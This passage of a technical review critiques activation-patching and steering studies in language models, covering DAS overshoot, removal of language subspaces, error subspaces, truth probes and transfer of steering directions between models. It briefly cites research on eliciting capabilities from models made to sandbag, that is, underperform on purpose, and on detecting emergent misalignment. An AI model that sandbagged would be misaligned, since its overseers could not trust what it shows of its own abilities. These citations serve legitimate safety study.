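Directions extracted from a difference matrix are less exposed to this problem. The mean difference and the SVD directions are combinations of the observed differences, so they can't include a direction that is dormant in every example. DAS searches the full activation space without this restriction. In the toy network, the SVD returns (1, 0, 1)/√2, and patching along it copies the whole hidden state.

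### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Patching a direction found by DAS often changes the output more than patching the entire activation. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the median DAS score is two to three times that of the whole-state patch. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) trace this excess mainly to the training objective.

Their argument starts from the fact that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of the difference add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. Suppose the difference is (1, 0) and the gradient is (1, 1). Patching the whole difference has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between the two vectors has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect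 of −0.207. If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole difference has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues' three-neuron example is the same kind of case.

If every example has the same gradient direction, at an angle θ to the mean difference, the best single direction has

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole patch. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's measurements at the last layer, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which allows an effect about 3.3 times too large.

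DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer rises, so it tends to find directions whose effect is too large. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared it with a squared error whose target is the effect of replacing the whole input. They tested both at the last token of the final layer, where patching the whole state has exactly that effect. Across 14 models, the median effect with cross-entropy ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the correct size. With the squared error, the effect was typically 3% off.

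In six small models, patching the cross-entropy direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. For example, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the verb at layer 10 while Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review. Patching the whole state produced 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while patching the learned direction produced 86%. Much of the excess arises because the patch changes how later layers attend to the patched position. Holding attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess but left 90% of the total whole-state effect.

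Testing on new data doesn't solve the problem, because the extra push can be the same for every example. On test prompts from RAVEL, a benchmark about facts such as a city's language, cross-entropy DAS still exceeded the full effect in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could exceed it.

A recovery curve should include the whole-state patch at the same layer and token. If patching a learned subspace recovers 90% of a gap and patching the whole activation recovers 30%, the strong run's activation does not produce most of that 90% by itself. The whole-state patch is a better reference than 100%, since patching two words in Pythia-410m moved the output by about 120% of the full effect. The mean difference and PCA are safer than DAS here because neither is trained to maximise an effect, but picking the layer and k with the highest recovery may bring back some of the same bias.

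### Removing a language subspace

Removing directions can also give misleading results, as Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* with directions related to language. Zhao and colleagues had earlier suggested that suppressing such directions in the middle layers could improve multilingual reasoning. Punglia and colleagues used the same maths problems in 11 languages. They built one subspace from each language's average activation, and another by subtracting each problem's average over its translations and applying PCA to what was left.

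With ten directions, the second subspace captured 30% to 46% of the squared length of differences between translations. The measurement used a new set of problems and the middle layer where the first subspace captured least. Ordinary PCA without language labels captured more than the subspace of language averages in two of the four models. The language subspaces therefore overlap heavily with directions along which the activations already vary a lot.

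Punglia and colleagues then removed ten directions and tested whether a probe could still identify the language. The table shows the accuracy of fixed probes trained before the removal. Chance accuracy is about 9%.

| Model | Language averages removed | Label-free PCA removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
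| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 29.1% | 100% |

New probes trained after the removal identified the language from the remaining directions with over 99.7% accuracy in every setting. The old probes had relied partly on the removed directions, so a fixed probe's failure doesn't show that the information is gone. The random control is easy to pass here, because ten random directions held only about 0.3% of the translation differences in Qwen2.5. Label-free PCA is a more informative control, and removing its directions damaged the old probes about as much as removing the language subspace did.

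A successful new probe doesn't show that the model uses the remaining information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) removed two, four or eight of the directions that a probe relied on in a small transformer. Accuracy on the model's own task hardly changed, although removing random subspaces of equal rank caused substantial drops. The model had only 64 coordinates, so removing eight random directions took out an eighth of the space, which is a much harsher control than it would be in a large model.

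Punglia and colleagues also tested how the edits affected answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, they weakened the subspace in the middle layers and strengthened it in the upper ones. They measured how often responses were correct, how often they were in the language of the question, and how often they were both (joint accuracy).

| Edit | Accuracy | Right language | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
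| Ten directions, half strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction, standard strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The edit with the highest accuracy made the model worse at the task as posed, because many correct answers were in the wrong language. Removing one direction did slightly better on both criteria. However, Punglia and colleagues selected it from 37 configurations using the same 250 problems on which they measured the improvement, so the 1.6-point gain may shrink on new problems.

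They then tried to get the same accuracy gain without editing activations. They left each question in its own language but replaced the worked examples and the answer cue with English or Chinese versions. Averaged over the nine other languages, the English versions raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered the share of responses in the right language by 65 points. The Chinese versions raised accuracy by 3.4 points and lowered that share by 95 points. The gain from removing ten directions could therefore come from a switch to an easier language, without any improvement in the underlying reasoning. In GLM-Z1, English examples plus an explicit request to answer in the original language avoided the switch. Accuracy was 74.6%, against 70.8% with the usual prompt, and the share of responses in the right language rose from 94.5% to 97.0%.

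## Correct and incorrect answers from the same model

A model that solves a problem in one attempt and fails in the next has at least some of the ability it needs, so a small change to its activations might make it succeed more often. Li and colleagues make this claim most explicitly. They argue that the outputs of certain attention heads drift into a low-dimensional error subspace when reasoning goes wrong, and that moving them back improves the answer.

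### Manifold-Guided Attention Steering

For each attention head and each problem, Li and colleagues subtract the head's average output in correct runs from its average output in incorrect ones. They apply an uncentred SVD to these differences and keep the k leading directions. Let P be the projection onto those directions, a the head's current output, and μ its average output over the correct runs on all problems. While the model writes a new solution, the method computes a score at every token:

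score = ‖P(a − μ)‖².

This is the squared distance from the correct-run mean, measured only within the subspace. If the score exceeds a threshold, set at a chosen percentile of the scores in correct training runs, the method replaces a with

a − αP(a − μ).

With α = 1, the head's component in the subspace becomes its correct-run average, and the rest of its output stays the same.

Li and colleagues tested detection on held-out problems, using heads from four layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A few heads distinguished wrong runs from right ones with an AUROC above 0.65. That is a modest signal, and length could explain some of it, because they scored each run by its highest-scoring token. If token scores were independent draws from one distribution and wrong runs were twice as long as right ones, the wrong run would contain the higher maximum two thirds of the time, giving an AUROC of 0.67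 without any error signal. They chose which heads to steer by average score instead, which mostly avoids this problem.

They then steered the best one or three heads:

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama, steered | Gemma-4-E4b | Gemma, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 47.8% | 53.0% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.9% | 91.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.1% | 60.4% | 56.0% | 60.4% |
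| MBPP (programming) | 56.2% | 57.4% | 58.7% | 60.4% |

Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, but the 95% intervals overlap. On MATH-500, the intervals without and with steering are 42.8–51.6% and 48.6–57.4% for Llama, and 57.2–65.6% and 60.6–69.0% for Gemma. The steered and unsteered models answered the same 500 problems, so overlapping intervals don't rule out a real effect. Steering gave Llama 26 more correct answers. If steering corrected b wrong answers and made c right answers wrong, the standard error of b − c without a real effect is about √(b + c). A net gain of 26 is therefore significant at the 5% level if fewer than about 176 answers changed between right and wrong. For Gemma's net gain of 17, the limit is about 75. Li and colleagues don't report how many changed.

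A bigger concern is that Llama's 53.0% is the best result from six settings that Li and colleagues tried on MATH-500 itself. The six average 50.7%, so a setting chosen in advance would probably have gained about three points rather than five. Accuracy also varied oddly with the correction's strength, α. With three heads, it was 50.2%, 49.8%, 49.2% and 53.0% as α rose from 0.3 to 1. If the correction removed a cause of errors, we would expect a stronger correction to help more, though the effect might only appear near full strength.

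Comparisons with other steering methods are fairer, since their best settings were also chosen on this benchmark. For Gemma, however, adding a fixed vector to selected heads gave 64.6% on MATH-500, one problem short of the new adaptive method, and the same 91.3% on GSM8K. The adaptive method had a clear advantage in programming, where the fixed vectors lowered Gemma's HumanEval score to 46.3%.

### What the gain does and does not show

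If the gain is real, changing a few directions in the output of one or more heads improves some answers. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that right and wrong runs differ in only a few directions. Li and colleagues report neither k nor the explained variance, so the subspace might account for 90% of the variance in the differences or 10%. They also don't test a random subspace of equal rank, so other directions in the same heads might work equally well.

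The correctness labels matter less than the name "error subspace" suggests. An uncentred SVD does not depend on which run was correct, so the labels affect only the mean μ, the threshold and the choice of heads. The score also does not depend on sign, so an output displaced away from the typical error scores as high as one displaced towards it.

The method may therefore work by pulling unusual outputs back to the average, along directions in which any two solutions tend to differ. That could prevent some mistakes even if there is no low-dimensional space of correctness. A good test would be to fit the subspace to pairs of correct runs, keeping the same μ, heads and rule for setting the threshold. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would not depend on directions specific to errors.

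The score can also depend on a problem's topic. Li and colleagues use pairing to fit the subspace, which cancels the topic, but they compute the score by subtracting an average over all problems, which does not. A geometry problem might therefore exceed the threshold because it is about geometry.

*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does test a related method against a random control. The method compares the average activation of individual MLP neurons in right and wrong runs on the same problems, and keeps neurons whose average changes sign. Steering about 50 of them, or 0.03% of the total, worked best. In Qwen3-1.7B, this raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, from 47.8% to 60.9%, while steering random neurons lowered it to 34.8%. The choice of neurons seems to matter, but these percentages correspond to 11, 14 and 8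 correct answers out of 23, and a random edit that damages the model is an easy control to beat. On MATH-500, the gain was only 1.6 points.

### Reasoning as a trajectory

An average over a whole run doesn't show when correct and incorrect solutions separate. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct label each step of its GSM8K solutions, and recorded the activation just before each label and just before the final answer. Between the first two steps, final-layer activations moved about the same distance in correct and incorrect solutions (170.1 and 169.8). Between the last step and the answer, they moved 115.0 in correct solutions and 101.6 in incorrect ones.

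A classifier trained on the late activations, reduced to 128 dimensions by PCA, predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.87, while early activations gave about 0.63. The best layer averaged 0.852 over three random seeds, compared with 0.649 for the number of steps and 0.765 for features of the output probabilities. Balancing the lengths of right and wrong solutions hardly changed the result.

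The late activations therefore contain information beyond length and simple measures of confidence. But the model answered each question only once, so we can't tell from the AUROC whether they reflect a bad attempt or a hard question. The weak early score is some evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, since the model has already processed the question by then. Difficulty may, however, show up in the activations only as the model works on its answer.

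The predictor also transferred poorly. Its AUROC fell to 0.73 on MATH-500, 0.64 on MMLU (a broad knowledge test), and 0.60 on GSM8K when the model could choose its own format, whereas a general correctness direction should still predict well when the format changes.

Sun, Dong and colleagues also tried to fix solutions. For each step number, they averaged the activations of correct runs to get an ideal trajectory. When a new solution strayed too far from this trajectory, they moved its activation back along 32 directions. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step questions and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step ones, with almost no change on shorter questions. These gains correspond to 13 more correct answers out of 171 and 5 more out of 65.

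The 32 directions are the leading principal components of correct runs alone, so they reflect whatever varies among correct solutions. Their number is therefore not an estimate of how many directions separate correct from incorrect answers. Sun, Dong and colleagues also report results only for rank 32, so fewer directions might have worked as well.

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how far activations move from one token to the next, regardless of direction. In reasoning models, especially the Qwen3 family, activations moved further in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. Response length was a competitive predictor of correctness, but some signal remained among responses of similar length. Such a measure could work even if the differences between correct and incorrect runs pointed in hundreds of unrelated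 directions instead of lying in a fixed subspace.

### Sorting corrections into 256 clusters

In *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) built a library of corrections, rather than the single correction that should fix many errors if they shared one direction. They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 training problems and looked for the first abrupt reversal in the layer-16 activation of each wrong solution. At that point, they subtracted the wrong solution's activation from the activation at the same position in a reference solution. They grouped these differences into 256 clusters, then made the cluster averages perpendicular, which left 142 vectors. When the model later shows a similar reversal while its next-token prediction is uncertain, the method discards the last token, adds one of the vectors and generates the token again.

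Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 28.8% to 44.0%, while a single fixed vector, without detection or rollback, gave 29.0%. On 100 validation problems, accuracy rose from 38.1% with 32 clusters to 44.3% with 256. At face value, these results suggest that different mistakes need different corrections.

The evidence for this is weak. The fixed vector differs from the full method in three ways at once, and Gupta and Kumar don't test rollback with a random vector. The gain from more clusters is about six points on 100 problems, where each accuracy has a standard error of about five points. The clusters are also tiny, because each wrong solution gives at most one difference. A failure rate of 71%, as on the test set, would give about 700 differences, or fewer than three per cluster. Gupta and Kumar also report a result for 1,024 clusters, which 1,000 problems could not fill under the procedure they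 describe.

Some of the variety probably comes from wording, because two solutions usually have different words at the same position. The spectrum of the final vectors is also uninformative, because their top ten components hold about 7% of the variance, the same share (10/142) that ten of any 142 perpendicular vectors of equal length would hold.

Still, the average difference could be low-rank even if different mistakes needed different local corrections. Suppose wrong runs have 500 tokens and share a shift of length 1 at every token. At the five tokens around the mistake, they also have a shift of length 10 in a perpendicular direction specific to that mistake. The specific shift accounts for 99% of the squared length at those five tokens. Averaged over the run, its length is only 0.1, so it accounts for 1%. Differences between whole-run averages would look almost rank-one, while differences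 at the moment of error would look high-rank. The shared direction might help detect that something is wrong, but it wouldn't show how to fix it.

The text of solutions gives some evidence that wrong answers differ from right ones in varied ways. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) compared right and wrong reasoning by the same model on matched problems and found no universal sign of error. Wrong solutions from OLMo2-13B were shorter and contained less checking than right ones, but these differences were small or reversed in Llama.

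### True and false statements

Researchers can avoid differences between long solutions by giving a model short statements that are true or false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of each statement. They measured how much of the activations' total variance lay along the probe's direction, and along the largest direction perpendicular to it. These are the results for layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

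| Statement | Truth direction | Largest other direction |
|---|---|---|
| One fact ("The city of Paris is in France.") | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| One negated fact | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Count over two cities | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| Count over five cities | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| Two counts over six cities | 1.1% | 34.8% |
| Arithmetic, one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| Arithmetic, two operations | 0.7% | 36.0% |
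| Arithmetic, three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

A small share doesn't always mean poor classification. For counts over two cities, the probe had an AUROC close to 1 with only 3.3% of the variance. To see how this works, suppose true and false statements are equally common, their averages lie a distance δ apart along some direction, and each group has a normal distribution with standard deviation s along it. Then

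variance along the direction = δ²/4 + s²,

AUROC = Φ(δ / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With δ = 4 and s = 1, the variance is 5 and the AUROC is 0.998. If the activations have a total variance of 20, the direction holds 25% of it. If the total is 500, it holds 1%, but the AUROC is still 0.998. Classification depends on how far apart the groups are relative to their spread along the direction. The share of variance also depends on everything else that differs between the statements.

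The 29% for joined facts may therefore reflect the dataset as much as the model, since those sentences follow a single template. Harder tasks also show a real loss of separation, with an AUROC of only 0.82 for counts over five cities.

Transfer between tasks depended more on the number of steps needed to check a statement than on its subject. A probe trained on one-operation arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks, but did much worse on arithmetic with more operations. A probe trained on two-city counts scored 0.57 on five-city counts. The model can check a two-city count by comparing two facts, so it may not be counting.

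Transfer also depended on the layer. Probes trained on single facts were almost perfect on such facts from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. This would happen if the probe direction encoded whether the city and country match, since "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true even though Paris and Australia don't match. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both single facts and negated statements. Bürger and colleagues had earlier found a two-dimensional truth subspace at layer 12, with one direction for truth and another that reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues found that the two directions were equally strong at that layer, but that the reversing direction dominated before it and faded afterwards. Two dimensions may therefore describe the computation only at some layers.

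The prompt also affects the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact and "Answer:" after it, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. With the question but no "Answer:", the two directions stayed closely aligned. All these experiments used statements given to the model, and Poulis and colleagues didn't relate the directions to the model's own answers, which might be false even if its activations distinguish true statements from false ones.

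### Error, difficulty and uncertainty

A direction that separates right from wrong answers could track the error itself, the difficulty of the problem or the model's uncertainty. These usually occur together, but they predict different results in controlled comparisons:

| Comparison | Tracks error | Tracks difficulty | Tracks uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers to the same problem | Differs | Same | Usually differs |
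| Correct answers to easy and hard problems | Same | Differs | Usually differs |
| Confident and hesitant wrong answers to the same problem | Same | Same | Differs |

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that even among problems a model had solved, unstable answers and longer solutions were associated with problems that were harder for other models. Dong and colleagues predicted failure on AIME with an AUROC of 0.83, using only the model's activations on the prompt. The model had not yet written anything, so the predictor must have used something about the problem or the model's initial processing of it.

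The obvious check for uncertainty is to compare a probe with the model's own output probabilities. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) did this for models that write code, using problems with both correct and incorrect attempts. In DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842 and token entropy scored 0.838, though on only 19 problems. In the Qwen2.5-Coder experiment, the probe scored 0.677 and the model's confidence scored 0.703, so reading the activations added little in either case.

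Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question controls for question difficulty, but the remaining signal may still not be the error itself. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of pairs, while a language model that read only the text did so in 72%. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the incorrect response stated its answer earlier than the correct one did, and 52% of the time otherwise, so it may mostly detect how early a response states its answer. Steering the model along directions from such probes did not improve its answers.

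In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that "correctness" mixes several things. They repeatedly restarted Qwen3 models from points along the models' own wrong maths solutions. Some problems were too hard for the model, which almost never succeeded even from the beginning. Some solutions were near misses, where a restart could still succeed from every point tested. In the rest, the model could recover until it made a fatal step, after which it almost never did.

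A probe trained on final correctness had an AUROC of 0.81 in the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that used only features of the text. The probe rated 81% of the solutions with a fatal step as more likely right than wrong, but only 47% of the near misses. It also missed about 80% of the failures on problems beyond the model's ability, which a probe that mainly tracked difficulty should have detected most easily. The pattern fits better with a probe that tracks uncertainty, because it detects mistakes when the model could still go either way but misses them when the outcome is already settled.

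The correctness probe scored a solution with a fatal step above a near miss in 76% of pairs. Another probe, trained on how often restarts succeeded and applied to the same activations, did so in 40%. The probes' training differed in several details besides the labels, so we can't attribute the reversal to the labels alone. But a direction that "predicts correctness" clearly depends on how researchers train the probe as well as on the model.

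Subhnil and colleagues also tried to locate the step where a solution goes wrong. No single probe did better than a rule that used the solution's length to guess a late step. This counts against the idea that activations drift detectably when the error occurs. However, the probes read the residual stream in two layers and could have missed a signal in individual attention heads.

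## Stronger and weaker versions, and transfer to other models

Correct and incorrect runs of one model differ partly by chance. Researchers can get a steadier contrast by comparing two versions of a model, one of which reliably performs better. Balasubramanian and colleagues did this and proposed the Master Key Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a capability corresponds to a direction in a low-dimensional subspace, moving activations along that direction brings out the capability, and a linear map can transfer the direction to another model.

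### From two versions to one steering vector

Their first contrast uses a single base model and two prompts. One prompt asks for reasoning and ends with "Let's think step by step." The other asks for the answer and ends with "Answer:". In the second contrast, a base model and its post-trained version both read the step-by-step prompt. The method then has six steps:

1. For each of n questions, record the activation at the last token of the prompt in both versions, and subtract.
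2. Combine the differences into one direction v, using either their mean or the first principal component of the centred differences.
3. Run the weaker source version and the target model on the same questions with a shared prompt. This gives two matrices of ordinary activations, X_S and X_T. Apply an SVD to each and keep the k leading directions, V_S and V_T.
4. Find the k × k matrix W that minimises ‖X_S V_S W − X_T V_T‖².
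5. Map the direction into the target: v_T = V_T Wᵀ V_Sᵀ v.
6. While the target writes, rescale its activation h to length one at every layer, add α times v_T (also at length one), and restore the original length of h.

The method matches layers by relative depth, so layer 20 of a 40-layer target uses the direction from layer 14 of a 28-layer source. The last step keeps the length of h, so steering changes only its direction. If v_T is perpendicular to h, α = 0.1 turns the activation by about 6 degrees. For the step-by-step contrast, the best values of α ranged from 0.05 to 0.5, or 3 to 27 degrees at each layer.

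### What an effective rank of 4 to 12 could mean

Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated the number of directions from the entropy of the difference matrix's spectrum. As they added questions, the entropy levelled off between 1.4 and 2.5 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), which gives an effective rank of about 4 to 12. It rose sharply between 16 and 64 questions and only slowly between 256 and 512, so they conclude that finding an accurate direction takes at least 64 questions.

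Because they did not centre the matrix, a shift shared by every question could produce this count by itself. If the shift accounts for 80% of the squared length and the rest is spread evenly over 100 other directions, the entropy is 1.4 nats, an effective rank of 4. If it accounts for 60%, the entropy is 2.5 nats, an effective rank of 12. The entropy would also vary with sample size in much the same way. In the 80% case, the expected entropy is about 1.0 nats with 16 questions, 1.3 with 64 and 1.4 with 256.

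In the step-by-step contrast, part of the shared shift probably comes from punctuation. One prompt ends in a full stop and the other in a colon, so every difference includes the contrast between those two tokens. This adds nearly the same vector to every row, which lowers the effective rank. The post-training contrast avoids this problem because both versions are given the same prompt, but it can still contain a large shift unrelated to reasoning.

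A shared shift may be what makes the model reason rather than an artefact. A prompt that ends in a full stop without asking for reasoning would be a useful null comparison.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, report a similarly low effective rank of 3.7 to 7.0 for models made to underperform. However, they used the participation ratio and counted one direction per layer instead of one difference per question. The directions also depended on how the models were made to underperform.

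### Transferring step-by-step reasoning

The transferred direction often had a large effect. The table shows accuracy with the direct prompt, the direct prompt plus steering, and the step-by-step prompt. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Target, with source in brackets | GSM8K: direct | Steered | Step by step | MATH: direct | Steered | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B (14B) | 9.2% | 56.0% | 64.4% | 8.0% | 20.1% | 17.9% |
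| Qwen1.5-14B (7B) | 16.0% | 74.4% | 77.3% | 16.0% | 31.2% | 26.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B (1B) | 10.0% | 63.4% | 53.8% | 9.7% | 15.1% | 15.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B (13B) | 10.0% | 36.1% | 53.8% | 9.7% | 14.3% | 15.3% |
| gemma-2-9B (2B) | 3.0% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 3.5% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| gemma-2-2B (9B) | 5.8% | 9.5% | 13.3% | 6.2% | 6.4% | 8.9% |

Steering tends to help where the step-by-step prompt helps, and it barely affects gemma-2-2B, which gains little from the prompt either. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that steering, like a prompt, can bring out an ability the target already has but can't add a missing one. This seems right, and it limits what the direction can represent. A direct prompt makes the model answer almost at once, so much of the gap between the two versions comes from whether the model can write out intermediate steps.

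The source model doesn't seem to need much ability. The step-by-step prompt raises gemma-2-2B's GSM8K accuracy by only 7.5 points, yet the direction taken from the smaller model raises gemma-2-9B's by 57 points. The direction more likely encodes the request to reason than the ability to do it.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, studied the same kind of contrast without transfer between models. They took the mean difference in activations between step-by-step and direct prompts and added it to the activations of the same model. They also tried features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation using a few of many learned directions. The table gives GSM8K accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

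| Model | Direct prompt | With the mean difference | With one to ten sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 68.4% (88) | 73.3% (83) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 34.6% (32) | 60.0% (141) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 16.2% (46) | 74.0% (243) |

Accuracy rose only when the model wrote more. In Llama, steering with a single feature changed the most likely first token from a number or symbol to "Let". That feature was more active under step-by-step prompts, but its activity barely correlated with whether the answer was correct under either type of prompt. He et al. therefore interpret the feature as a sign that the model has entered a reasoning mode.

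The feature does more than track formatting. It was less active than under the direct prompt when the model was told to restate the problem with words like "First" and "Next" but not to calculate. Suppressing 25 such features in Qwen3-4B also cut accuracy under the step-by-step prompt from 61.1% to 12.1%, although responses stayed long.

### When the source contributes only a sign

The settings that worked best raise a more serious doubt about what the method transfers. Balasubramanian and colleagues list the best settings for 24 combinations of model pair and benchmark, and in three of them k = 1. V_S and V_T are then single directions and W is a single number w, so the map becomes

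v_T = w (V_S · v) V_T.

The result is a multiple of V_T for any v. The method rescales it to length one before adding it, so the source direction can determine only its sign at each layer. Even that sign may mean little, because all three cases used the first principal component, whose sign is arbitrary.

These settings nevertheless produced large gains. With k = 1 and four questions, gemma-2-9B rose from 21.0% to 74.3% on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. With k = 1 and the 13B source, OLMo-2-7B rose from 10.0% to 36.1% on GSM8K. In both cases, the steering vector was the leading direction of the target's own activations, so the gains are not evidence that a capability direction moved from one model to another. Without centring, that direction is typically close to the average of the activations. Steering with it might work if the shared prompt already put the target into a state close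 to reasoning.

The other 21 combinations used k between 4 and 1,024, so the source direction could matter there. But Balasubramanian and colleagues don't compare the source direction with a random one put through the same map. That control would be especially useful for their transfers between model families. A direction from Qwen1.5-14B raised gemma-2-9B to 60.5% on GSM8K, almost the same as the 60.1% it reached with a direction from gemma-2-2B. The similar scores could mean that different families represent reasoning alike, or that the choice of source hardly matters.

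*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses a stricter test for directions mapped between models. It compares each one with controls of the same length: a random direction, a perpendicular direction, and a direction from the wrong layer or source. A mapped direction passes only if every control has less than half its effect.

### Transferring the gains of post-training

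The contrast between base and post-trained models is closer to a real difference in skill, because both versions receive the step-by-step prompt. The results vary much more for this contrast. The table shows AGIEval Math accuracy for transfers from a smaller model to a larger one, with both the direction and the map estimated on MATH problems. The last column gives the recovery fraction.

| Target | Source | Base | Steered | Post-trained | Recovery |
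|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 4B | 61.1% | 71.3% | 67.8% | 152% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4B | 53.6% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.5B | 52.2% | 55.5% | 65.7% | 24% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3B | 50.7% | 54.0% | 70.6% | 17% |
| gemma-3-12B | 4B | 33.1% | 33.7% | 76.7% | 1% |

The headline result, for Qwen3-14B, is an outlier, and its baseline looks too low. The post-trained Qwen3-4B scored 75.6%, well above the post-trained 14B model's 67.8%, and also did better on the other three benchmarks. The test procedure is a likelier explanation than the larger model being worse at maths. The procedure left out the chat templates that post-trained models normally receive, required a special answer format and cut responses off at 4,096 tokens.

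If the post-trained 14B model could at least match the 4B model, steering would recover at most 70% of the gap on AGIEval Math. That would be impressive for a method that needs no training, but it wouldn't surpass post-training. The steered 14B model also scored below the post-trained 4B model on three of the four benchmarks, so anyone who could extract the direction already had a stronger model for those tests.

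The result depends on the estimation data too. When Balasubramanian and colleagues used 32 AGIEval questions instead of the larger MATH set, the steered 14B model scored 64.1%. For transfer in the other direction, from 14B to 4B, the 32 questions raised the 4B base model's score from 52.3% to 58.9%, while the MATH data lowered it to 49.5%. An accuracy near 60% on 32 questions has a standard error of almost nine points, so choosing settings this way is very noisy.

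The steered models began their answers with a narrower range of phrases, such as "To solve the", and their wrong answers contained fewer repeated passages. Balasubramanian and colleagues compare this with claims that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing good answers more likely. Steering may instead prevent some derailed or badly formatted answers without improving the mathematics. Balasubramanian and colleagues rarely saw formatting problems in models above 7B, so formatting probably doesn't explain the 14B result.

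A post-training difference can have a specific effect within one model. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), adding such a difference to the base Llama-3.1-8B raised the rate at which the model caved to misleading cues from 0.18 to between 0.87 and 0.88, while adding a random direction of similar length left the rate at 0.17 to 0.18. It is an open question how much of this specificity remains when the difference is mapped to another model.

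### Does a low-rank map imply a low-rank capability?

Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the map's error grew when k exceeded about 128, and took this as strong evidence that low-rank transformations capture capabilities better. However, steps 3 and 4 fit the map to ordinary activations, without using the difference between the versions. Its rank therefore measures how many directions of general activity the researchers can align from a given number of questions, not how many directions the capability occupies.

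The limit of 128 also depends on the sample, which contained 512 questions. On the questions used for fitting, squared error can't rise as k grows, because a larger k gives the fit more freedom. A rising error makes sense on new questions, where overfitting shows, although their description mentions only one set. For roughly normal data, least squares with k inputs and n examples multiplies the unpredictable part of the error by

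1 + k/(n − k − 1).

With n = 512, this factor is 1.3 at k = 128, 2.0 at k = 256 and 4.0 at k = 384. With 5,000 questions, it would be only 1.05 at k = 256, so the best k should rise with more data.

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, fitted a similar map with centred activations and a penalty on large coefficients to reduce overfitting. They chose k by prediction error on separate validation data and got 256 for all three pairs of models. Some of Balasubramanian and colleagues' best steering settings also used ranks above 128, including k = 256, 512 and 1,024. In eight of the 24 combinations, k equalled the number of questions, so the map could exactly reproduce the activations it was fitted to. However, steering at k = 256 and 512 caused some of Qwen1.5-14B's answers to switch to Chinese.

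A low-rank map can work well without reflecting low-rank structure. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) shows this with maps that translate intermediate activations of GPT-2 Small into the form used at its last layer. A map trained with a rank-64 correction came within 7% of the error of a full-rank map. But the full-rank map's correction was not low-rank, since its best rank-64 approximation kept only 59% of its squared size. Quite different maps can give similar predictions because they only need to agree on activations the model actually produces.

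Successful alignment between models is also weak evidence about capabilities in particular. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) aligned five models with ordinary linear maps, without using any contrast between stronger and weaker behaviour. When a new text's activation was mapped from one model to another, the nearest of 32 candidates was the same text 70% to 97% of the time, against 3% by chance. Different kinds of models evidently share a lot of linear structure, so a capability direction may transfer only because most directions do.

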